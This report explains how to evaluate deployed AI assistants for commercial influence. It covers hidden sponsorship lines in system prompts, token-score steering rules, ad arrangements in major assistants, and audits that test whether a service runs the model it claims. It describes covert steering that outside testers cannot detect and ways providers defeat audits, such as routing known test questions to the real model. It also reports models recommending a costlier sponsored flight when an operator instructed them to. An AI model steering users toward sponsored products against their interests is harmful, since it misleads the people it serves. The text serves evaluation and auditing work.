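# Evaluating deployed AI systems whose behaviour mixes user, operator and commercial influences

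## What shapes a deployed assistant's answer, and who can see it

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot, is a software product that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that a company has trained on a very large body of text. To write an answer, the model repeatedly assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one. Much testing of these models happens before release, on questions that the testers wrote themselves. Evaluating a deployed assistant means finding out what the product does once the public uses it, and why. The cause is usually harder to establish than the behaviour, because several parties influence every answer.

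Suppose a price-comparison company runs a shopping assistant. A user says her back hurts in the mornings and asks which mattress to buy with her $800. The assistant recommends the Larkfield (an invented brand), adds two sentences on why it suits bad backs, and links to a shop. She would see the same answer whether the Larkfield is the best choice for her, the company earns a bigger commission on it, its maker has filled the web with flattering pages, or the model learned to favour the brand in training without anyone intending it.

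### One answer, step by step

The developer is the company that trains the model, and the operator is the company that builds a product on the model and sets its instructions and tools. One company can be both. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. The served system is everything that produces the answer on the user's screen, including the model.

Well before anyone asks about mattresses, the developer trains the model on text from the web and elsewhere, so a brand with thousands of reviews influences the model more than a new one. The developer then fine-tunes the model on example answers. Preference training comes next: people or other models rate answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind that rates well. If the raters preferred one confident recommendation to a list of five, the assistant will tend to name one mattress.

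The served system starts the conversation with a system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and is usually hidden from the user. Here it might include the line "where two products suit the user equally well, name the partner brand first". The system then adds the user's message and whatever the product has stored about her, such as a remark last month about a small bedroom. A retrieval component searches the web or a catalogue and adds the pages it finds to the model's input. Tools add live prices, stock and delivery dates. A tool can shift the recommendation without any instruction to do so. If the price tool covers only shops that have a contract with the operator, a mattress from any other shop appears without a price, and the assistant will probably leave it out.

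The model now assigns its probabilities, and the sampling settings govern how the software draws from them. The draw is usually partly random, so the same question can bring up the Larkfield on Monday and a rival on Tuesday. Whoever runs the serving software can also intervene here, as Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, sets out. Each candidate token $w$ has a score $z(w)$ before sampling, and a rule in the software can change that score to

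$$z'(w) = z(w) + \lambda\, s(w)$$

where $s(w)$ measures how well the token fits some outside aim and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. Say three mattress brands start with equal scores, so that each has a one-in-three chance. Adding 1 to the Larkfield's score lifts its chance to about 58% (that is, $e/(e+2)$) and leaves the other two at 21% each. The rivals still turn up now and then. The system prompt has not changed, and neither have the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Camargo treats commercial steering of this sort as a possibility that follows from the technique, and works with illustrative numbers rather than measurements of a real product.

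Finally, a filter may check the text and block or rewrite part of it, such as a claim that the mattress cures back pain. An advertisement may appear below the answer or, in designs researchers have proposed, inside its sentences.

Camargo lists eight components behind the answers a user receives: the base weights, fine-tuning, preference training, hidden instructions, retrieval, changes to the model's internal activations while it runs, changes to token scores, and sampling settings. The shopping assistant also has stored history, tools and filters. An outside tester generally gets only samples of the finished text and cannot tell from these alone which component was responsible.

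### Who can move the answer, and why

The user wants a good mattress, and she influences the answer through her wording and what she lets the product remember. The operator wants commissions and returning customers. It chose the model and controls the system prompt, the catalogue and the tools. The developer earns money from model access, subscriptions or advertising, and influences the answer mainly through training. An advertiser pays for a position and chooses its bid and the advertisement's text. A third-party seller may pay nobody, but it writes the product page that the retrieval component fetches.

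These interests produce several kinds of commercial influence, which evaluators should distinguish because the remedies differ. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, separate paid advertising, in which an outside company pays the platform, from self-preferencing, in which the platform favours its own products without outside payment. If the price-comparison company launched its own mattress and the assistant began to favour it, that would be self-preferencing. They treat steering by third parties separately, as when a seller adds text to its product description that pushes the model towards its brand, without the platform's involvement. They match paid advertising with disclosure, self-preferencing with antitrust enforcement, and third-party steering with better platform security.

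Training for engagement is another commercial influence, but an evaluator who only counted brand names would miss it because it favours no particular brand. If a developer rewards answers that keep people talking, its assistant might ask four questions about sleep before it names a mattress. Longer conversations leave more room for advertisements and build a habit of coming back.

Commercial influence, then, is a change in the system's behaviour that serves a paying or owning party's interest, compared with a stated baseline. Qiu and Mei write it as a difference between two probabilities:

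$$\text{effect} = P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c)$$

Here $x$ is the promoted product, $u$ the user's preferences, $c$ the situation and $\pi$ the commercial intervention; $\varnothing$ means no intervention. The notation $do$ means that someone sets the intervention, as in an experiment, rather than collecting conversations where it happened to be present. If the assistant recommends the Larkfield to 30% of such users with the partner line in the system prompt and to 20% without it, the effect is 10 percentage points.

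Commercial influence on an answer is hard to measure because there are several possible baselines. An evaluator could delete the partner line, keep the line but assume the operator earns the same commission on every mattress, or use a price tool that covers every shop. Each baseline can give a different figure for the same answer, so a figure means little until its author says which one was used.

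Influence can also extend beyond naming a product. Qiu and Mei distinguish four levels: the product the assistant mentions, the framing of the information, the user's next action, and her long-term preferences. In the mattress example, these would be the word "Larkfield", the suggestion that a new mattress is the answer to back pain, the link to one shop's checkout, and a gradual shift in what she thinks a good bed costs. Both the deployed advertising and the academic designs they survey concentrate on product mentions, which are the easiest to spot.

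### Commerce in the main assistants at the end of 2026

Qiu and Mei went through the companies' official documentation and recorded these arrangements as of May 2026.

| Assistant | Commercial feature, May 2026 | What the company states |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads below responses on the Free and Go plans | Ads carry labels, stay visually apart and do not influence answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ad block below the response, triggered by the whole conversation in a session | An "ad voice" explains the ad's connection to the conversation |
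| Google AI Overviews (AI summaries in Google Search) | Ads above, below and in some markets within the overview | Ads come through Google's existing auctions |
| Meta AI | Shopping mode; chats may inform ads across Meta's platforms | No disclosure of paid placement in the chat |
| Perplexity | Product cards, and direct purchase for US users | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
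| Claude | None | No ads beside conversations, no advertiser influence on responses, no unsolicited product placements |

They left out the Gemini app, Grok, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek, among others, because they found no official documentation of paid advertising in those assistants. The lack of documentation does not show how those assistants treat products.

ChatGPT has changed most since May. OpenAI began testing ads for logged-in adults in the United States on February 9, 2026 (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By October 21, it had extended them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). Ads still appear only on Free and on Go, a cheaper paid plan, and not on Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu accounts. They appear below responses and now also while users wait for ChatGPT to make an image,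 a format that Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* showed live in November.

According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, a free-plan user who asks ChatGPT about mattresses may get an ad chosen using that topic, her rough location and her device type. If she allows personalisation, the system can also use her past chats and stored memories. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* said in October that personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Advertisers supply "context hints", which describe conversations where their product might be relevant, but OpenAI tells them that the hints do not work as exact keywords. OpenAI's stated ranking rule has also become more commercial. In February it wrote that the most relevant ad would come first, but the October help page lists advertisers'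 bids as well as relevance.

OpenAI has also begun selling businesses conversations with users. In September it started testing Sponsored Agents, which *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as chats with a business-sponsored agent that open after a user clicks an ad. In November it gave businesses a free version. Digiday's *OpenAI's new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* reports that Benji Shomair, OpenAI's head of monetisation, called the free version organic and the sponsored one paid, and said the agent behind both should be the same. This complicates any baseline, because a mattress company, for example, can now have the same sales conversation with users whether or not it pays. OpenAI's always-on assistant, "dots", can make purchases and has no ads. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* reports that OpenAI would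 not rule them out and did not disclose how much weight the assistant gives to price, reviews and other signals.

Google has been expanding ads in AI Mode, the conversational form of its search engine. In late October it announced ads there for 10 more countries, including India, Australia and Canada, and introduced ads on follow-up questions in the United States (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). The same month it started testing ads for people who connect their own apps to AI Mode, a group that saw no ads in March. According to Google's updated help text, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*, ads are not based directly on a Gmail inbox, but summaries and inferences from connected apps can inform them.

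The Gemini app may be the next assistant to carry ads. In December, *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reported on a Google DeepMind job advertisement that pointed to ads based on users' conversations. There is no launch date. *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said in January that there were no plans for ads in Gemini.

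### "Ads do not influence answers" is a claim to test

OpenAI states on its help page that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers cannot shape or rank responses, and that ChatGPT cannot see the ads by default. These claims may be true, but they come from a company whose ad business was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Nobody can confirm them by reading the page, so they are hypotheses about the served system.

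Separate systems would also block only the most direct route, in which the text of an ad enters the model's input and affects the answer. Even that route has a documented exception. A user can press "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad, which shares the ad with the model, and if the chat-history setting is on, ChatGPT can refer to that conversation in later chats. OpenAI says that advertisers do not influence those responses either. Separation would not settle whether advertising revenue affects how the developer trains the next model. On that question, OpenAI promises that it does not optimise for time spent, but testing this would require different evidence.

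Company statements go out of date as well. In April OpenAI loosened its ad placement rules so that medical, legal and financial advice no longer blocked ads by default, but it still barred ads from sensitive personal conversations. Four months later Search Engine Journal found that the February launch post still described the older, stricter rule, although OpenAI had updated that post three times.

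OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not changed its measures of consumer trust. That is weak evidence on this question, because studies that Qiu and Mei cite found that users often fail to notice ads embedded in a chatbot's text, and people who don't notice an influence have no reason to trust the product less.

### Four terms, with the mattress

A **counterfactual** is what the system would have done had one influence been different and all else the same. Here, the question is whether the assistant would still have named the Larkfield given the same user, words and retrieved pages, but no commission. No one can observe both versions of the same conversation, and a single rerun is weak evidence because sampling is partly random. Evaluators therefore compare how often the assistant names the Larkfield with and without the commission.

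A **confounder** affects both the influence under study and the behaviour that the evaluator measures, and so distorts the comparison. OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations about personal health, so a user who mentions her sore back may see no ad. Her back pain may also lead ChatGPT to recommend a firmer mattress. Someone who compared conversations with and without ads would therefore find different mattress recommendations in the two groups, even if the ads had no effect.

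The answer can also influence which ad appears. With personalisation on, OpenAI can use the model's own responses, among other things, to choose an ad. If an assistant names the Larkfield purely on its merits, that answer could prompt a Larkfield ad, so a match between ads and answers would be very weak evidence that ads shape answers.

An **interaction** occurs when the effect of one influence depends on the level of another. In an invented example, the partner line in the system prompt raises the Larkfield's share of recommendations from 20% to 22% when retrieval returns few pages about it, but from 30% to 60% when retrieval returns many glowing pages. The line's overall effect therefore depends on how often each setting occurs.

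**Prevalence** is the share of real conversations or turns in which a behaviour occurs. A laboratory test might find biased recommendations in 40% of its responses because its prompts were designed to provoke them. In real use, perhaps 2% of conversations include a request for a product recommendation and 5% of those produce a biased one, for a prevalence of 0.1%. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, so if each had one conversation a week, even 0.1% would be more than 1.2 million conversations a week.

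### What each party can see and change

The developer knows how it trained the model and can train it differently or run two versions side by side. If it is also the operator, it can in principle see nearly everything that shapes an answer. OpenAI, for example, holds the chats and selects the ads. Digiday reported that it also keeps the transcripts of the business agents' conversations, so the companies those agents represent get only the themes. A developer that only rents out its model sees less, and may never learn what commission the price-comparison company earns on a Larkfield.

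The operator has its own system prompt, its logs, the retrieved pages and the commission table. It can delete the partner line for half its users and compare the results. But it cannot see how the model it rents was trained, and if the developer replaces that model during the test, the results may shift for reasons unrelated to the partner line.

The user sees only her own conversation. ChatGPT gives her some controls and a page that explains why she got a particular ad, but these are of little use for testing whether ads affect the answers. Turning personalisation off changes which ads appear but does not remove them. Temporary Chat has no ads, but it also works without memory. The ad-free option on the Free plan lowers her message limit and can remove tools such as image generation. OpenAI says that going ad-free does not change how ChatGPT answers, but a user who wanted to check would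 be changing several things at once.

Outsiders, such as researchers or journalists, can do what users do, but repeatedly and systematically. They can open test accounts (accounts that imitate users to record what the product shows) and vary the wording, country or subscription. They can also plant a product page of their own and check whether the assistant picks it up. They cannot see the system prompt, the bids, the stored profiles of real users or the date of the last model update unless the company shares them or a court or regulator makes it do so.

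## Why outputs alone do not show which influence was at work

A journalist with a few hundred test accounts can measure quite precisely how often the shopping assistant names the Larkfield. If the rate is 30%, she can attribute some of that to the commission only if she knows how often the assistant would have named the Larkfield without it, and which part of the served system makes the difference. She can't learn either by collecting more answers from the same assistant.

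### The effect depends on what replaces the influence

Qiu and Mei define the effect as the probability that the system recommends the product under $do(\pi)$, with the commercial intervention imposed, minus that probability under $do(\varnothing)$, with no intervention. Statisticians call such a difference an average treatment effect. Here, the average is over the randomness in the system's answers for one kind of user in one situation. Calculating the overall effect also requires averaging over users and situations, weighted by how often each occurs in real use.

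The baseline $\varnothing$, meaning no commercial influence, is hard to define. The served system has no setting that turns commercial influence off, so the evaluator has to decide what the system should look like without it. Removing the system prompt doesn't give a neutral baseline, because the model keeps the brand preferences it learned in training.

In the earlier example, deleting only the partner line reduced the share of users who were recommended the Larkfield from 30% to 20%, an effect of 10 points. Suppose the operator instead replaces the line with an instruction to name the cheaper of two equally suitable products, and the share falls to 12%. The effect is then 18 points. If the entire system prompt is removed, suppose the model falls back on the brands that appeared most often in its training data and names the Larkfield to 34% of users. The effect is then minus 4 points, and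 the operator could truthfully say that its instructions, taken together, make the assistant less likely to recommend its partner.

All three subtractions are correct, but they measure different things. Deleting only the partner line tests whether that line changed the advice. Using an empty system prompt also removes the operator's other instructions, such as staying within the user's budget, so that comparison measures the combined effect of the whole prompt.

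Qiu and Mei list neutral baselines among the open problems because any baseline has to be robust to random sampling and small changes in the prompt. They consider framing harder still, since commercial steering and a model's ordinary habits both affect what a response emphasizes and omits. They also note that their framework gives no formal identifiability results, so the formula defines the quantity but doesn't establish when the available data are enough to calculate it.

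### Two systems with the same answers

Even with an agreed baseline, a tester who sees only answers cannot tell which component produced them. Camargo proves a version of this for score rules, which add $\lambda s(w)$ to the score of each token $w$ before sampling.

Fix one context. Let $P(w)$ be the base model's probability for each possible next token and $Q(w)$ any other set of probabilities, provided that $Q$ gives no weight to a token that $P$ rules out entirely. Camargo's proposition is that some score rule always turns $P$ into $Q$. The proof simply writes the rule down:

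$$s(w) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

Adding $\lambda s(w)$ to a token's score multiplies its probability $P(w)$ by $\exp(\lambda s(w)) = Q(w)/P(w)$, which gives $Q(w)$. The new probabilities already add up to one, so the software's usual rescaling does not change them.

Here is the same step with three brands, treating each name as a single token and setting $\lambda$ to 1.

| Brand | Base model, $P$ | Added to the score, $\log(Q/P)$ | Probability multiplied by | Served, $Q$ |
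|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.51 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | +0.51 | 1.67 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

Suppose another developer trains a model on reviews that happen to favour B, and this model gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 without a score rule. A tester who drew a million answers from each system would only learn those three numbers more precisely. The same applies to whole answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a rule can make the same adjustment at every step.

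Camargo calls the proposition deliberately simple. It applies only to someone who observes outputs and nothing else. The paper is conceptual and does not establish that any major provider secretly steers its assistant.

A further, practical objection is that the rule in the proof requires $Q/P$ in every context, so a rule that imitated a differently trained model on all topics would be about as complicated as that model. A company that wanted to sell mattresses would more likely use a cruder rule, such as adding a fixed amount to the score of the partner's name whenever mattresses come up. A tester with some idea of the unsteered probabilities could look for that constant increase across many questions. Finding it would be evidence of steering, but only under an assumption about how companies steer, which the tester cannot confirm from the answers.

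Camargo extends the point to hidden prompts, retrieval and further training, which can also produce overlapping behaviour. The proof doesn't cover these, since a system prompt, for example, cannot necessarily produce every possible distribution. But the mattress case requires much less than that, only two components that can each raise one brand from 20% to 30%.

### Interacting influences have no unique shares

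There may be no single answer to how much of a result was due to the operator and how much to the user, even if the operator cooperates, switches the influences on and off, and reports every rate exactly.

Each cell in the invented figures below gives the share of answers that recommend the sponsored product. The cells differ in whether the operator's system prompt contains a sponsorship note telling the assistant to favour a partner brand, and in whether the user asks for a comparison table.

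| | User does not ask for a table | User asks for a table |
|---|---|---|
| No sponsorship note | 10% | 5% |
| Sponsorship note | 60% | 12% |

The note adds 50 points when the user doesn't ask for a table, and 7 when she does. The difference between the two effects, −43 points, is the interaction. Perhaps the table puts cheaper mattresses next to the sponsored one, which makes the recommendation hard to justify.

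With both influences present, the rate is 12%, 2 points above the 10% with neither. If an analyst splits those 2 points by adding the note first and the request second, the note contributes +50 points and the request −48. If the request is added first, it contributes −5 and the note +7. Both splits sum to +2, and there is no reason in the data to prefer either.

Shapley averaging avoids having to choose an order by averaging each influence's effect over every possible order. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a group's gains among its members. The note's average effect is $(50 + 7)/2 = +28.5$ points and the request's is $(-5 - 48)/2 = -26.5$, which again sum to +2.

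That average is a consistent way to divide the effect, because the contributions add up and do not depend on which influence is counted first. It does not predict what would happen if the operator deleted the note. Deleting it would lower the rate by 50 points among users who do not ask for a table and by 7 among those who do, so neither group would see a fall of 28.5. If one user in ten asks for a table, the fall across all users would be 45.7 points ($0.9 \times 50 + 0.1 \times 7$), which is the number an operator or regulator would need.

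The note's contribution can't be read as a percentage of responsibility, because it would be 1,425% of the 2-point change. The figures also depend on the baseline cell and can change if the analyst splits one influence into two. The method needs a rate for every combination of influences, which means 1,024 rates for ten influences that are each either on or off.

Records from a live product usually fill only some of the table's four cells. If the operator never removes the note, the records contain only the 60% and the 12%. An analyst would see that sponsored recommendations are 48 percentage points less common when users ask for a table, but couldn't tell what effect the note has. Filling the other two cells requires an experiment that removes the note.

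### What a reference copy can rule out

Camargo's two systems look alike only from outside. If the tester has a reference copy of the model, meaning the same weights running under known settings, she can put the same question to the copy and to the live service. Say the copy names A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the service with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. One measure of the gap is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

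$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.3-0.5| + |0.5-0.3| + |0.2-0.2|\right) = 0.2$$

So 20 answers in every 100 would have to change to turn one set into the other. The tester has detected a difference but hasn't attributed it, because any of the components on Camargo's list could have caused it, from further training to the sampling settings. She can narrow the list by adding components to the copy. If the operator hands over its system prompt and the copy then also gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the prompt is enough to explain the gap. If a gap remains, it comes from a component she hasn't reproduced.

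Token probabilities let a tester make such comparisons with fewer queries. Estimating a rate of 30% to within 3 points takes about 900 sampled answers, whereas a service that returns probabilities can give the number in one reply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that a single token of input and a single token of output were enough to detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. But that method detects only that something has changed since the last check, and does not identify what. A tester looking for a score rule also has to know whether the service reports probabilities from before or after the rule acts, because those from before will not show the steering.

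Outsiders have no copy of a closed model's weights, so the closest thing they have to a reference is the developer's own endpoint (the address to which software sends its requests). *AgentProv* (2026) proposes using that endpoint to audit resellers, which claim to sell access to another company's model. The method works for that purpose, but it cannot reveal a preference that the developer built into both its endpoint and its consumer product, because the reference would have the same preference.

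### Is the service running the model it claims?

A reference copy is useful only if the live service is supposed to be running that model, and resellers have a reason to substitute a cheaper one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem: do two piles of text come from the same distribution? The tester sends the same prompts to both systems and compares the answers token by token. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

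$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y'_P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

where $y_P$ and $y'_P$ are two answers from the reference, $y_Q$ and $y'_Q$ two from the service, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over such pairs. The function $k$ counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If answers resemble others from their own pile more than answers from the other pile, MMD is large. To judge how large is suspicious, the tester shuffles the two piles together many times and recalculates, which gives the values that chance alone would produce.

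With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt from each side, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had quantised (stored at lower numerical precision, which saves money) or watermarked. It was much less able to detect the mildest change, half-precision weights. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for under a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Those services will have changed since, so the result is best read as showing that such discrepancies occur. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test.

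Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code, and the test could often detect the change in how the model continued Wikipedia passages. Full fine-tuning apparently changes a model's output well outside the subject it was trained on. So if a service matched its reference on Wikipedia text but not on questions about mattresses, a tester would have some reason to suspect a component that acts only on shopping questions, such as a tool, a retrieved page or a score rule. This is only a hint, because the result comes from one small model and training could in principle produce the same pattern. A service that passes on Wikipedia text may still steer every mattress question, so the audit prompts have to cover the subject under suspicion.

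*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports several ways to defeat these checks. When only 20% of the answers came from a quantised model, the MMD test flagged the mixture about as often as it would raise a false alarm. Classifiers used to distinguish quantised models from the originals by their text scored around 50%, the same as guessing. Asking the model to identify itself didn't help much, because a system prompt that began "You are LLaMA" led other companies' models to misidentify themselves. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

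A difference in output text does not prove that a provider has changed the model, because differences in hardware and software are enough to change a token. Cai and colleagues removed the randomness from sampling and sent 100 queries to several services and to their own copies of two models, and the outputs never matched exactly. Token probabilities were more sensitive to changes in the model, but they also varied between set-ups, and a provider can stop reporting them.

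Newer tests are cheaper and more sensitive. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model tends to repeat the same wrong answer. The test detected all 155 substitutions tried across 16 endpoints and flagged none of the 16 honest controls. In simulations, it caught 95% of services that sent only 15% of requests to a substitute. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints.

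In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use even simpler questions, which ask a model to pick from a short list of items such as numbers or colours. The method works because models choose some options more often than others. An audit asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with 5,000 stored reference answers. They tested it on 240 pairings of a claimed model with a substitute. For the four models whose costs they analysed, an audit cost less than five cents and was correct more than 99.5% of the time. With only ten answers per question, accuracy for one of the four, GLM-5.3, was about 91.5%.

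These tests detect differences in behaviour, but honest providers also change how their systems behave. Miao and colleagues found that changing the configuration can trigger a rejection even when the model stays the same, and they state that their test alone cannot distinguish substitution from retrieval, tools or other changes in serving.

In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often audits of coding assistants raise false alarms. They ran an honest service with the open model Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations. Gao and colleagues' test rejected every audit in which the honest service had switched the model's reasoning mode off. Fang and colleagues' test flagged 67.5% of audits under a legitimate preset with reasoning on. *AgentProv* examines which of several equivalent tools a model picks, because system prompts were expected to disturb this choice less than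 they disturb wording. In Lu and colleagues' re-implementation, its false alarms exceeded the promised level in all 18 settings.

Collecting more data makes false alarms more common. Lu and colleagues prove that if an honest configuration differs at all from the reference, a test sensitive to that difference will reject it almost surely as the sample grows. When they enlarged their own audits from one batch of tasks to four and compared them with the default configuration only, the average false-alarm rate on the open models rose from 23.7% to 37.0%. The test correctly detects that the two distributions differ, but this difference is not evidence of a swapped model. Loosening the threshold does not solve the problem either, because some honest changes of configuration altered the assistant's behaviour more than a switch to a cheaper derivative of the model did.

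Their remedy is to list the configurations that a provider may legitimately use, run the claimed model in each, and reject the claim only if none of them can explain all the evidence. This controlled false alarms in all 18 settings, compared with 12 for Fang and colleagues' test and 1 for Gao and colleagues', and it separated most substitutes almost perfectly. It still missed some models made by blending the claimed weights with those of a close relative. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for partial substitution differently. A configuration change tends to shift all the answers a little, while a substitute that handles some of the requests produces a few answers that are very unusual for the claimed model.

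These methods are designed to detect a swapped model, which is a related but different problem from detecting commercial influence. Auditors of resellers treat the system prompt as a complication, and Lu and colleagues' method allows for it. But the sponsorship note is in the system prompt. If the list of permitted configurations includes prompts with such a note, the service passes. If it doesn't, the auditor may conclude that the provider swapped the model when it only added the note. The user could not learn from either result that her mattress recommendation was sponsored.

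### Configuration logs and attestation

Checking the configuration is the direct way to find out whether a sponsorship note exists. A useful log would record each version of the model, system prompt, retrieval source, score rule and sampling setting, with dates. In the three-brand example, it would show whether a rule was adding 0.51 to brand B. The dates matter because an operator can change any of these without renaming the model, so "this model favours brand B" may be true in March and false in April.

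A log is still the operator's own account, and attestation is meant to remove some of the need to trust it. The model runs in a protected part of the processor, and the hardware signs a statement about the code and data it loaded. Camargo proposes that the statement include the time and hashes (fingerprints that change if the file changes) of the weights, the score rule, the sampling settings and the serving code. An approved auditor could read the confidential files, and anyone could then check that the live service was using those files. Camargo's basic formula for the signed statement has no separate entry for the system prompt or the retrieval set-up, though a fuller manifest later in the paper includes both. An operator could pass a check on the weights and score rule alone with the partner line still in place.

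Speed doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one graphics processor with and without such protection. The protection reduced throughput by about 15% with a single request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to commercial use. But users would have to trust the hardware maker, and providers would have to agree to take part or be legally required to.

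Attestation can establish that the partner line was in the system prompt when the assistant recommended the Larkfield, but not how many of those recommendations depended on the line. The evaluator can find that out only by removing the line and running the system again.

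## Switching one influence on and off in the laboratory

In a laboratory test, researchers take the operator's place by writing the system prompt, along with the user's request, and sending both to a model. They can then delete a sponsorship note, which no outsider could do in a live product. This lets them measure both rates in Qiu and Mei's formula, though for a system they built themselves.

### A paired test, step by step

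In the example of the user with the sore back and $800, the researcher fixes everything the model will read, including the system prompt, the request and a list of mattresses with prices. She makes a second copy that differs only in the partner line, and runs each copy many times. A grader, which can be a model or a person, records whether each answer recommends the Larkfield, and she compares how often the two copies led to that recommendation.

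*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) studies brand bias in product recommendations using a template. The model reads a description of the user and of two products, and must end its answer with a line naming A or B, which makes grading easy. An extra claim in a product's description varies across three strengths. For skincare, the mildest appeal to authority mentions input from dermatologists, and the strongest cites a Stanford laboratory, a journal article, an award and a 97% recommendation rate. If the model picks a product more often each time the claim gets stronger, that is better evidence that the claim matters than a single comparison would be.

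Deleting the partner line also shortens the prompt and removes a mention of the brand, and either change could affect the answer. A careful researcher therefore adds a third version with a sentence of similar length that mentions the brand without favouring it.

One request says little about shopping in general. Suppose she writes 20 requests and runs each 50 times with the line and 50 times without it, and the Larkfield's share is 30% with the line and 20% without. If she treats the 1,000 answers on each side as independent, the effect is 10 points with a 95% interval of ±3.8. That interval is too narrow for a claim about shopping requests in general, because 50 answers to the same question are not 50 separate pieces of evidence about other questions. She should instead calculate one difference for each request and treat the 20 differences as her data:

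$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference, $s_d$ the standard deviation of the differences, $n$ the number of requests, and $t$ a multiplier from standard tables (about 2.09 for 20 requests). If the standard deviation is 15 points, the interval is ±7.0, so the effect could plausibly be from 3 to 17 points.

Running the same requests more often doesn't help much. In this example, chance in the 50 answers accounts for about a third of the variance between requests, and the rest comes from real differences between them. Doubling the runs per request would narrow the interval to ±6.4, while doubling the number of requests would narrow it to ±4.8 and require the same number of answers.

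### Varying several elements at once

A factorial design runs every combination of the elements under study, such as the four combinations of a sponsorship note and a request for a comparison table described earlier. Every answer counts towards both comparisons, so the researcher can estimate the average effect of each element with no more answers than a test of one element would need.

Estimating an interaction takes more answers than estimating an average effect equally precisely. With 100 answers in each of the four cells and rates near 50%, she can estimate either average effect to within about 10 percentage points, but the difference between the note's two effects only to within about 20. Halving the 20-point margin takes four times as many answers.

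When there are many elements to vary, researchers can set each one at random in every trial instead of testing every combination. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a study of AI agents that shop on a user's behalf. They built a mock online shop and randomised the products' positions, prices, ratings and reviews, as well as which products carried a "sponsored" tag or the platform's endorsement. Since the tag fell on cheap and expensive products alike, price could not systematically distort the comparison between tagged and untagged ones. The agents favoured endorsed products and those in the top row of the page, but they chose a product less often when it carried the sponsored tag. An openly commercial signal can therefore make a model less likely to choose a product, at least when the signal is a label on a listing, though an instruction from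 the operator can have a very different result.

### A flight assistant with sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models the role of an assistant on a flight-booking website. A user wants to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and two flights are available. One costs between $500 and $699. The other, from a sponsoring airline, costs between $1,200 and $1,500, a little over twice as much on average. The basic system prompt contains an instruction to prioritise displaying flights from the sponsors, but the model is still free to recommend the cheaper one.

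For each trial, Wu and colleagues drew three sponsors at random from a list of 23 airlines, because otherwise a model that often recommends Emirates anyway might appear to be following the sponsorship instruction. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, which gives each rate a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time, averaged over users and reasoning settings. Grok-4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Qwen-3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The figures for individual models call for some caution. For poorer users, for example, the paper gives Gemini 3 Pro's rate as 27% in its introduction but 0% in its results section.

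Every version of the prompt contained a sponsorship instruction, so the study has no rate for the same assistant without one, and strictly it does not measure the effect of sponsorship. Without the instruction, a model would probably rarely choose a flight that cost twice as much as another with a similar schedule, so most of Grok's 83% probably comes from the instruction. A few hundred trials without it would have been enough to measure the missing rate.

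The models recommended the sponsored flight to wealthier users 64.1% of the time (±6.6 points) and to poorer users 48.6% of the time (±6.2). Each group had at least 2,300 answers, which would give margins of 2 points or less if the answers were independent, so the wider margins presumably allow for differences between models.

But the users differed in more than wealth. The wealthier users included a neurosurgeon and a senior attorney, and were travelling to a concert, a retreat or a holiday. The poorer users included fast-food and warehouse workers, and were travelling because of trouble at home or at work. The 15.5-point gap could reflect income, occupation or the reason for the trip.

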